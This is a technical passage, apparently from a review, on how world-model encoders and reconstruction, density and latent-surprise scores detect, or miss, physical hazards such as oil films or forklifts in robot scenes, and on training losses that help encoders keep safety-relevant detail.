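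The errors in the decoded forecasts also depended on the encoder. Models built on reconstruction encoders invented convincing objects that were wrong for the task, such as a basket or towel. Those built on abstract encoders followed the task but were less precise about geometry and contact. In one example, V-JEPA 2.1's forecast did not open a drawer far enough. All six kept the static background accurate but made up details where the robot handled things. Comparing decoded forecasts with raw pixels would therefore give the highest error around the gripper even in normal operation, and many hazards occur there. Nilaksh and colleagues did not test hazard detection.

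### Pixel error counts area and contrast

Averaging over pixels gives a small hazard little weight, however dangerous it is. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the decoder leaves out an object that covers 6 by 6 pixels of a 64 by 64 frame and differs from the floor by 0.3. The object adds

(36 / 4096) · 0.3² ≈ 0.0008

to the error. A harmless change in lighting that brightens every pixel by 0.05 adds 0.0025, about three times as much. If R normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.0005, the object raises it by 1.6 standard deviations and the lighting by 5. An alarm set to ignore the lighting would miss the object.

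Engineers can instead average the error within small windows and use the highest result. In a 6 by 6 window, the object's error is 0.09 and the lighting's is still 0.0025. But small decoder mistakes also count for more. If the decoder misplaces an edge with a contrast of 0.8 by one pixel, a window along that edge has an error of about 0.11. Windows also barely help detect a faint hazard. A sheen that changes each pixel by 3 levels out of 255 has an error of only 0.00014, even when it fills the window.

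*XMatchAD* (2026) reports the same weakness in anomaly detection, where reconstruction methods respond strongly to large or conspicuous anomalies but often miss small or subtle ones. *Extending Reconstruction* (2026) found this in aerial and satellite-style images that record many wavelengths, where some targets are smaller than a pixel. Autoencoders that shrink the image before rebuilding it missed many of these targets or gave them weak scores. An intermediate step that removed false alarms also smoothed away faint targets, and a further stage had to recover them.

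### Noise that no decoder can draw

Unpredictable detail keeps pixel error high. Suppose each pixel of some moving leaves is randomly 0.2 or 0.8, and the encoder discards which value it takes. The decoder outputs 0.5, so every leaf pixel has a squared error of 0.09, as much as each pixel of the object in the example above. If the leaves cover between 3 and 7 percent of the frame, their contribution to R varies between 0.0027 and 0.0063. That variation can easily hide the object's contribution of 0.0008, and the window with the highest error will usually be among the leaves.

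Dividing each pixel's error by the variance the model predicts there would help, much as the detector in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* does with its prediction errors. If the predicted variance is 0.09 among the leaves and 0.0001 on the floor, a leaf pixel scores 1 and the object on the floor scores 900 per pixel. The same object in front of the leaves scores about 1. The division that stops a hedge from causing false alarms could therefore also make a child stepping out of it hard to detect.

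Chen, Moradi and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Mismatching*, avoid redrawing the image. They train a network on normal images to turn random noise gradually into a picture. To test a new image y, they mix it with noise x₀:

x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t y

The direction from the noise to the image is y − x₀. At several values of t, the network gives the direction that would lead to a normal image, and the squared difference between the two directions is the anomaly score for each pixel. On MVTec AD and VisA, this method was competitive with established reconstruction detectors, including some that use large pretrained encoders. Detectors that work from pixels can therefore do well on industrial defects, though this one has to run the network once for every combination of starting noise and t.

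Unpredictable detail still contributes to this score. Chen and colleagues prove that, for an ideal network, the average score is the sum of two parts. One is the uncertainty that remains even with perfect knowledge of the images being tested. The other measures how far their distribution departs from that of normal images, which is zero when the two match and never negative. An alarm has to detect the second part on top of the first.

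### Decoders that reproduce the anomaly

A decoder can also accurately reconstruct an anomaly absent from its training data. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove this for linear autoencoders, which have the same blind spot as SubspaceAD. If all normal data lie on the diagonal, at points such as (1, 1) and (2, 2), a linear autoencoder that reconstructs them exactly also reconstructs an anomaly at (1000, 1000).

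They found similar gaps in an image autoencoder trained on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. They deliberately searched its latents and found an image that resembled none of these digits but had a reconstruction error of only 0.014. The best-reconstructed normal image had an error of 8.47, so any threshold that flagged the strange image would also flag every normal one. This happened even though the latent had only two numbers, so a small latent doesn't guarantee protection against this failure.

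Such gaps depended on the digits and the random starting weights, and sometimes they vanished after one pass through the data and returned after the next. An autoencoder can therefore work well in most tests and still miss an obvious anomaly. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for clearly anomalous images that the model reconstructs with low error before relying on it.

*CLIP Meets Diffusion* (2025) warns that when a model fills in a masked part of an image, it may extend an anomaly into that part if the mask doesn't cover the whole anomaly. Such models can also redraw normal images inaccurately, which causes false alarms.

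### When foreign images look more likely than normal ones

Some pixel models compute how probable an image is, but using low probability as a warning instead of reconstruction error can fail badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model, Glow, on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. Glow needed an average of 3.464 bits per pixel value for new photographs like those in its training data, but only 2.389 for the house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher probability, so Glow rated the unfamiliar images as more probable on average, by about 3,300 bits per image of 3,072 values.

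Variational autoencoders and PixelCNNs made the same mistake. When a Glow model was trained on house numbers instead, it did not assign higher likelihood to the animals and vehicles. Nalisnick and colleagues could partly explain the effect in a simplified version of Glow by how much the images vary.

A bell curve in many dimensions shows how this is possible. If each of 3,072 values has mean 0 and variance 1, the density is highest at the centre, but almost all samples lie about 55 units away from it. A picture at the centre would therefore have the highest density despite being extremely unusual. Similarly, a lens evenly covered in grey dust might produce frames that a model rates as more probable than any normal view of the warehouse. An alarm could also flag unusually high probabilities, but that would add more false alarms.

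Chen and colleagues' formula can fail in a similar way. Plain images leave little uncertainty, so an anomalous plain image can have a lower total score than a detailed normal one.

### Density scores from a JEPA encoder

JEPAs have no decoder, but Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Embeddings*, argue that they learn the density of their training data anyway and can flag outliers. Their JEPA-SCORE adds up the logarithms of the singular values σ of the encoder's Jacobian, which are the factors by which the encoder stretches tiny pixel changes in different directions:

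JEPA-SCORE(x) = Σ log σ_k

The argument starts from the requirement that latents follow a Gaussian distribution. Suppose each image is described by one number, and images are ten times as dense around one value as around another. To give both regions the same density in the latent, the encoder has to stretch the denser region ten times as much. The amount of stretching therefore indicates how common an image is.

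This works directly only if each latent belongs to one image. Balestriero and colleagues prove that when many images share a latent, training determines the density only up to a rescaling within that set of images, called a fiber. The encoder may stretch one part of a fiber more and another part less, as long as the total over the fiber stays correct. Training therefore does not determine whether an oily floor scores lower than a dry one with the same latent.

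Measuring the encoder's sensitivity at an input does not reveal changes along a direction that the encoder ignores everywhere. Suppose the input consists of two numbers, the robot's position x₁, which has a standard Gaussian distribution, and the amount of oil x₂. An encoder that outputs only x₁ produces perfectly Gaussian latents. Its Jacobian is (1, 0) everywhere, and its only singular value is 1, so the JEPA-SCORE is log 1 = 0 whether there is no oil or far more than in any training image.

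The experiments of Balestriero and colleagues support a more modest use of the score. On artificial data with a known density, its correlation with the true log-density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94. With pretrained encoders such as DINOv2, handwritten digits and pictures of galaxies tended to score lower than ordinary photographs, but these whole datasets differ from the training data far more than an oily floor differs from a dry one. Within classes of birds, flying birds scored high and sitting ones low, so a low score can result from an uncommon pose alone.

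Another reason for caution is that when Nalisnick and colleagues split Glow's probabilities into two parts, the higher probabilities for the house numbers came from the part that measures stretching. JEPA-SCORE consists entirely of a term of this kind, although the JEPA experiments did not show the same reversal.

*LeCellModel* (2026) applies the score to gene activity in single cells and treats it as relative, comparing cells only with others of the same type. A robot could likewise compare warehouse aisles only with other aisles. The score also takes a lot of computation, and larger encoders need more. *LeCellModel* uses a small network and estimates that each score would take about 2,000 times as much computation with a transformer of over 100 million parameters.

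### Detectors that combine two comparisons

*EfficientAD* (Batzner, Heckler and König, 2023) detects defects by combining local and global checks. A small "student" network learns to imitate a pretrained "teacher" on normal images. Each output depends on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so a difference between the two networks points to a local defect, such as a metal washer lying on a cable. For the global check, an autoencoder compresses the whole image to 64 numbers and predicts the teacher's output from them. This prediction fails when the overall arrangement is wrong, such as when there is a second cable.

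The autoencoder also blurs fine patterns in normal images, which would cause false alarms. The student therefore learns to predict the autoencoder's output too, including its usual mistakes, and the global score measures only the difference between their outputs. Batzner and colleagues put the local and global scores on a common scale before averaging them. The full detector takes about two milliseconds per image.

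EfficientAD's autoencoder reconstructs the teacher's features instead of pixels, and later detectors have mostly done the same. *CLIP Meets Diffusion* combines features from CLIP, which can miss fine detail, with features from inside an image generator. *Template-Based Feature Aggregation Network for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2026) found that reconstructing features from several layers of a pretrained network worked better than reconstructing the image. *SwinAD* (2026) reports that two reconstruction branches together detected and located defects better than either alone.

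These results support combining different comparisons, but they are weaker evidence for comparing raw pixels. A detector that reconstructs features can respond only to what its pretrained network encodes, so it may miss the same detail as the world model. Adding such a detector is most likely to help when its network and the world model were trained on different data or with different objectives.

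### Surprise when a sensor fails

Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, used both kinds of score to protect simulated vehicles from faulty sensors. For vehicles with several sensors, they measured the difference between the latent computed from the current readings and the one DreamerV3 had predicted. If the difference was unusually large, the system looked for the combination of sensors that made it smallest and ignored the rest. This kept performance high when up to five sensors failed, although at least one always remained intact.

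With a single camera, the system used reconstruction error. If the error exceeded its normal average by five standard deviations, the system first tried a cleaned-up version of the frame. If that also failed the test, it used the world model's prediction instead of the camera. In a driving task, this did better than the alternatives under glare, jitter, random noise and colour distortion.

These faults change much or all of the picture, and pixel error works best on such large changes. The six-pixel object above would stay far below a threshold of five standard deviations. Choosing the least surprising sensors also carries a risk that the tests did not cover. If only one of three cameras shows a person stepping into the road, leaving that camera out may give the lowest surprise, because a real hazard can raise the score in the same way as a broken sensor.

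### Combining the scores and counting false alarms

Latent surprise and pixel error usually have different units, so if they are added directly, the one with larger numbers dominates. To avoid this, engineers can express each score in standard deviations from its average in normal operation. The table compares three rules for when to sound the alarm, assuming that the scores are independent, follow bell curves and have a combined false alarm rate of 1 percent.

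| Alarm sounds when | Hazard raises only pixel error, by 4 standard deviations | Hazard raises both scores, by 2.5 each |
|---|---|---|
| Either score is high | 92% caught | 72% caught |
| The average is high | 69% caught | 89% caught |
| Both scores are high | 10% caught | 79% caught |

If the encoder ignores a hazard, the alarm should sound when either latent surprise or pixel prediction error is high. Requiring both to be high would make the alarm depend on latent surprise, which the hazard does not affect. Averaging the two scores is better for hazards that raise both moderately.

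Under the either-score rule, if each score has a 1 percent false alarm rate, the total can reach 2 percent, whether or not the scores are independent. Ward and colleagues set each score's threshold at a 15 percent false alarm rate, so an alarm that used two of their scores could reach 30 percent. To keep the total at 1 percent, engineers can allow each score half a percent. If a hazard raises only latent surprise, by 2.5 standard deviations, the alarm then catches it 47 percent of the time instead of 57 percent. Adding a pixel score that mostly reacts to leaves therefore makes the alarm worse.

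False alarms also add up across an image. If each of 1,024 independent patches exceeds its threshold once in a thousand normal frames, about 64 percent of normal frames will contain at least one false alarm. Engineers should therefore set the final threshold on the combined score for whole runs, using normal recordings not already used to scale the separate scores. Chen and colleagues reduce random false alarms by repeating their test from several noise images and keeping the lowest result for each pixel. Requiring the repetitions to agree is less risky in this case because they all examine the same pixels with the same network.

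The choice of score needs testing too. *GURU* (2026) applied several scoring rules to one JEPA encoder, trained on sensor readings from a small nuclear reactor, and found that the rules differed markedly in how well they detected injected faults. Two scores can also fail together. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that monitors and planners may share a point of failure if they use the same sensors or latents. A decoder and a latent alarm on the same robot usually share a camera, so engineers need to test them together with a dirty lens and in dim light.

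## Which changes to training make an encoder keep safety-relevant detail?

A decoder added afterwards cannot restore detail that the encoder has dropped, so researchers have also tried adding terms to the training loss. Such a term protects a detail only if dropping that detail would raise the loss. Reward labels on 2 percent of the data were enough to protect the relevant detail in Pendharkar's experiment, as were safety labels with a separate encoder in the maze. In both cases, the researchers already knew what mattered. Other terms use signals that robot recordings already contain, such as the robot's actions.

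### Recovering the actions from the first and last latents

Toso and colleagues train an extra network D that receives two latents, H steps apart, and estimates every action the robot took in between. Its loss is

L = average over t = 0, …, H − 1 of ‖ D(z₀, z_H)_t − a_t ‖²

This endpoint inverse-dynamics loss can replace SIGReg. If the encoder collapsed completely, D would receive the same input every time and could only predict the average action.

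The earlier system with one growing and one shrinking quantity shows why the number of steps matters:

next x_u = 1.25 x_u + a

next x_s = 0.85 x_s + 0.6 a

An encoder that drops x_u also satisfies a one-step version of the new loss, because the action equals (next x_s − 0.85 x_s) / 0.6. After two steps, however,

x_s = 0.7225 · (first x_s) + 0.51 a₀ + 0.6 a₁

and one equation cannot determine two independent actions. The growing quantity supplies a second equation, so an encoder that keeps both quantities allows D to recover both actions.

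Theorem 1 of Toso and colleagues generalizes this to linear systems of the form next x = Ax + Ba. Let F be the matrix that turns a state into its latent. The reachable subspace R_H contains every change of state that the robot's actions can produce within H steps, and the columns of B, AB, …, A^(H−1)B span it. If a linear D, with a constant offset, recovers the actions exactly, then

ker(F) ∩ R_H = {0}

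Here ker(F) is the set of state differences that leave the latent unchanged. The theorem means that the encoder cannot drop any difference that the robot's own actions could have produced within H steps. It requires recordings varied enough that, from almost every starting state, the possible action sequences fill a small region in all directions. A robot repeating a fixed routine would not meet this requirement.

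Exact recovery also limits the horizon H. If each action consists of m numbers, mH cannot exceed the size of the latent or the number of quantities in the state. A cart with a pole has four state quantities and a single-number action, so the horizon can be at most four steps. With longer horizons, the loss can still favour the unstable quantities. Over ten steps in the example, a first action of 1 shifts the final x_u by 7.45 and the final x_s by only 0.14, so that action is much easier to recover from x_u. A second theorem shows that unstable directions dominate the reachable ones as the horizon grows, provided the actions can influence them strongly enough.

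The experiments support this for unstable systems. On the cart-and-pole task, the linear controller that had failed in every trial with SIGReg succeeded in all ten with the endpoint loss. With the endpoint loss, a simulated two-legged walker covered 9.15 m on average, compared with at most 0.66 m for the SIGReg models and 14.43 m for a planner that used the true simulator. In a maze, where the ball does not run away by itself, the loss mattered little. A planner reached the goal in 90 to 100 percent of trials with the endpoint loss and 90 percent with SIGReg. These experiments tested control and planning, so they do not show how much the surprise score would improve.

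*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* applies a similar idea to scenes with small moving objects. This 2026 paper uses the same action decoder on observed and predicted latents, so both must encode an action's effect in a form the decoder can use. That could help latent surprise, which compares these two latents.

### Hazards that the actions do not affect

Theorem 1 does not protect information about anything outside the reachable subspace, such as a traffic light or a stranger's forklift. For example, Mootz and colleagues trained their maze model with the endpoint loss, yet its latent hardly changed when they moved a visible block. The encoder also received the ball's position and velocity, which were probably enough to infer most of the pushes without any information about the block.

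*Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) shows the same effect with a one-step inverse-dynamics loss and no other protection against collapse. In one test, the agent moved one dot on a white canvas while a second dot moved at random. The latent had 64 numbers but varied substantially in only two directions, which matched the two coordinates of the controlled dot. Recording the other dot would have increased the prediction error without helping to infer the action. In another test, the agent could move a triangle but not control its rotation. A decoder trained on the latents drew a blurred average of all orientations.

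Ivashkov and colleagues call the loss of information unrelated to the actions "a feature rather than a bug". That makes sense for planning among harmless distractions, but a forklift crossing a warehouse also moves independently of the agent's actions, as the random dot does, so the encoder could discard it too. The encoder can even lose detail about objects that the agent moves indirectly. In the block-pushing task, a linear probe explained 66 percent of the variation in the block's orientation for the inverse-dynamics model, compared with 93 percent for a model trained with SIGReg. The inverse-dynamics model did better on the agent's own position, with 99 percent compared with 95.

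Inverse dynamics can still make an encoder keep information about an uncontrollable hazard by accident if the recorded actions depend on that hazard, as with the drivers who brake for pedestrians. *Delta-JEPA* (2026) treats such cues as a weakness, because they let a model infer actions without learning what the actions do. Its model infers the action from the difference between two latents, so anything that is the same in both cancels out. This may improve the model of the robot's motion, but inverse dynamics then no longer helps the encoder keep information about a pedestrian who is standing still.

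*CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) instead reserves part of the latent for things the agent cannot control. Training makes the actions easy to infer from 128 of the latent's numbers and hard to infer from the other 64. Each part has its own predictor, and only the predictor for the first part receives the actions. The researchers then added two moving rectangles at the edges of the images in a task where a simulated arm reaches for a target. The success rate was 48 percent with the divided latent, 10 percent with the method of Ivashkov and colleagues, and 7 percent with LeWorldModel.

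The planner uses only the 128 controllable numbers, but an alarm could monitor all 192. A passing forklift might then raise the prediction error of the uncontrollable part. But only latent prediction and SIGReg encourage the encoder to keep the forklift in that part, so a predictable background pattern can still displace it. Byrd and colleagues also assume that the uncontrollable part of the scene never affects the controllable part. They say the model would need to be extended to handle a person working next to the robot.

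### Supervising the positions of objects

Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) found in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* that a JEPA can also lose the object the agent does control. In their simulation, the agent steers a red ball to a target while a white ball bounces around by itself. They trained a LeWorldModel with SIGReg and compared distances between latents with distances between each ball's positions. The correlation was 0.40 for the white ball and almost exactly zero for the red one. The latents had not collapsed, so the researchers concluded that avoiding collapse is "necessary, but not sufficient".

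Their remedy is an auxiliary head, a small network that must recover the objects' positions and sizes from the latent during training. Its errors also adjust the encoder, and engineers can remove the head afterwards. Each object has a bounding box b, which lists the coordinates of its centre, its width and its height. With several identical balls, the training target must not depend on which ball comes first in the list. Simply adding up the positions would lose too much, because balls at 1 and 3 have the same sum as two balls at 2. Zhu and colleagues therefore add up waves:

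y = Σ_i [ cos(Wᵀb_i), sin(Wᵀb_i) ]

where W is a fixed set of frequencies. With a frequency of 1, the cosines add up to −0.45 for balls at 1 and 3, and to −0.83 for two balls at 2. Using more frequencies makes it less likely that two different arrangements share a target.

With one white ball, the head raised planning success over four steps from 1.1 to 92.4 percent. With six, success rose from 1.9 to 67.2 percent. On four standard tasks, where the original model already worked, the gains were only 2 to 5 percentage points. In the test with one white ball, the head raised the correlation for the red ball to 0.43 but lowered the correlation for the white ball from 0.42 to 0.33.

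Unlike inverse dynamics, this supervision can make the encoder keep information about a forklift the robot can't influence. But it covers only the objects someone has chosen to include. The simulator supplied the boxes in these experiments, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that an object detector could supply them for real images. A detector that has never learned to recognize spilled oil would provide no box for it.

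### Keeping the effects of actions under visual noise

Qiao and colleagues address a related failure that they call causal dynamics information collapse, in which the model predicts nearly the same change in the latent for two actions with different physical results. Their method, AVL-JEPA, trains the model in two stages.

In the first stage, an action head infers the robot's actions from the current latent z and the change Δz that follows. It does so from the difference

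r = φ(z, Δz) − φ(z, 0)

where φ is a small trainable network. If the latent doesn't change, r is zero, so the head cannot infer the action from the starting scene alone.

The second stage teaches the model to ignore visual noise. About two thirds of the current frames receive random noise, but the prediction must still match the latent of the clean future frame. An encoder could make the match easier by discarding everything that differs between noisy and clean images, including useful detail. To prevent this, Qiao and colleagues freeze the action head but keep its loss, so that discarding information about the actions increases the loss.

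In the block-pushing task with strong noise, planning succeeded in 81.5 percent of trials with AVL-JEPA and 15.3 percent with LeWorldModel. AVL-JEPA also did better when the researchers made the colours more saturated, a change not included in its training, with 62 percent success compared with 14 percent. On clean images, both models succeeded in 96 percent of trials.

Qiao and colleagues also measured how far different actions separate the predicted latents relative to how far noise moves them, which bears more directly on latent surprise. In the block-pushing task, this ratio was 2.35 for LeWorldModel and 19.23 for AVL-JEPA. A higher ratio should make it easier to notice when an action has not had its usual effect, as when a robot's wheels slip. It does not help with a warning lamp that changes colour without affecting the robot's motion, and the reduced sensitivity to colour could even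 make the lamp harder to detect.

### Merging states that behave alike

A bisimulation encoder deliberately merges states that look different but behave alike. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Invariant Visual Representations for Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models*, train one on top of a frozen DINOv2. It reduces each image patch from 384 numbers to 32. For two states with latents w and w′ and recorded actions a and a′, it minimizes

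( ‖w − w′‖ − γ ‖T(w, a) − T(w′, a′)‖ )²

where T is the predictor and γ is a constant below 1. The distance between two latents should thus reflect how differently the states develop. The loss has no term for rewards, which the usual definition of bisimulation includes.

The bisimulation encoder is meant to represent views of the same maze alike when only the background differs, and to ignore moving coloured dots that don't affect the ball. When the background changed to an unfamiliar colour gradient, DINO-WM's success rate fell from 80 to 48 percent, while the model with the bisimulation encoder stayed at 78 percent.

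*Latent Safety Filters* explains that such merging is dangerous if the merged states are not equally safe. The recorded motion may not reveal the difference. Suppose a sign closes an aisle because of a gas leak. The robot rolls just as well with the sign as without it, so the loss favours giving both scenes the same latent. A reward that penalized entering closed aisles would separate them, but this version uses no rewards. For this loss, a person who never affected the robot's motion in the recordings is no different from the coloured dots.

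The missing reward term also means that the bisimulation loss by itself favours complete collapse. Let M be the largest distance between any two latents. If the loss is zero for every pair and the predictor's outputs are latents of real states, then M can be at most γM. Since γ is below 1, M must be zero, so all states share one latent. Other terms must therefore determine which differences survive.

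Training with a modified VICReg does not require the new encoder to preserve variation in its leading direction, because the direction with the most variation in the pretrained latents mainly recorded the background and layout. This helps the encoder ignore new backgrounds. But if oil changes the latent in much the same way as a new floor colour, the encoder can discard the oil too.

### Keeping every pair of inputs apart

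Distance preservation takes the opposite approach and prevents merging altogether. Ordinary protection against collapse is much weaker. *UniJEPA* (2026), for example, proves that at least some pair of inputs must have clearly different latents when its regularizer is close to its minimum. Two different aisles could be that pair, even if a dry floor and an oily one share a latent. A bi-Lipschitz encoder has to satisfy a condition for every pair:

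L · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ U · d(x, x′)

The lower bound is the earlier remedy for feature collapse, and the upper bound stops a small change in the input from causing a large change in the latent.

Two methods introduced in 2020 applied this idea to uncertainty estimation for image classifiers. Both estimate how unfamiliar an input is from the position of its latent among those of the training data, so feature collapse would undermine them. DUQ, by Joost van Amersfoort and colleagues, penalizes the network when its output responds too weakly or too strongly to small changes in a training image. This encourages sensitivity near the training data but does not guarantee it elsewhere.

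SNGP, by Jeremiah Liu and colleagues, builds the condition into the network. It uses residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. If the correction changes by at most α times as much as the input, with α below 1, the triangle inequality gives

(1 − α) ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖(x + g(x)) − (x′ + g(x′))‖ ≤ (1 + α) ‖x − x′‖

The lower bound holds only for layers that keep all the numbers they receive, so the layers that compress a frame can still map different inputs to the same output.

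A lower bound brings back the noise that invariance was meant to remove, as the earlier example of leaves and oil showed. With an upper bound as well, any encoder can amplify the oil relative to the leaves by at most a factor of U/L. In a residual layer with α = 0.5, L is 0.5 and U is 1.5, so the limit is threefold.

Engineers can still reduce the noise after training, because the latent contains both signals. Suppose leaves and oil move the latent in different directions, and in normal operation the prediction error has a standard deviation of 25 along the leaves' direction and 0.1 along the oil's. If the alarm divides the error in each direction by that direction's standard deviation, a sheen that adds an error of 1 along the oil's direction registers as ten standard deviations. This doesn't work if the oil and a harmless reflection move the latent in the same direction. Encoding the leaves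 also takes up room in the latent that other information could use. *Towards Safe World Models* describes this problem for irrelevant detail in general.

### Protecting hazards that nobody has listed

Safety labels, rewards, bounding boxes and specially chosen sensors such as infrared cameras help preserve detail about hazards that someone has anticipated. Engineers can often build a separate detector for those hazards. Prediction error in latent space was attractive because it might also catch hazards nobody anticipated, so methods that need no list of hazards are especially valuable.

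Depth is one such signal. *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (2026) adds it to the training of world models on recordings from outdoor robots. A depth image shows the shape of an obstacle even if no one has labeled the obstacle, but it would barely show a film of oil, which is almost flat.

Training a model to reconstruct future states can make its encoder keep information about hazards that grow. Lutkus and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct whole sequences of physical states from its predicted latents. For linear systems, they prove that this preserves the unstable motions needed for control, given a long enough sequence and a large enough latent. If the encoder dropped the doubling quantity in the earlier example, the reconstruction error would be large after ten steps. The proof assumes that the full state is available during training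 and that the robot's actions can stabilize the system. It doesn't cover a fire that spreads by itself, though the fire's growing effect on the recorded state could similarly lead the encoder to keep information about it.

The table shows which hazards each signal should make an encoder more likely to keep. The entries are inferred from how the losses work, not from a test of all four signals on the same hazards.

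| Signal added to training | Load that starts to tip | Passing forklift | Faint film of oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's actions | Yes, if the actions affect it | No | Only if recorded motion reveals it |
| Depth | Yes, once its shape or position changes visibly | Yes | No |
| Reconstruction of future states | Yes, if the state includes its tilt | Only if the state includes it | Only if the state includes it |
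| Distances between images | Yes | Yes | Yes, but weakly |

Preserving distances between images covers the most hazards but also keeps the most noise. The other signals keep less noise because each is based on an assumption about which details matter. For inverse dynamics, these are whatever the robot can influence, and for depth, they are whatever has a shape. Combining several signals would cover more hazards, but an added loss term may have little effect, as the jointly trained model in the maze showed.

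Engineers can estimate how well a remedy covers unlisted hazards by withholding some known hazards from training. If they can stage ten, they might train on seven and then measure how far the other three move the latent and the surprise score. The separate safety encoder in the maze has not been tested this way. Its labels covered collisions with the walls and the block, the only hazards in that maze.
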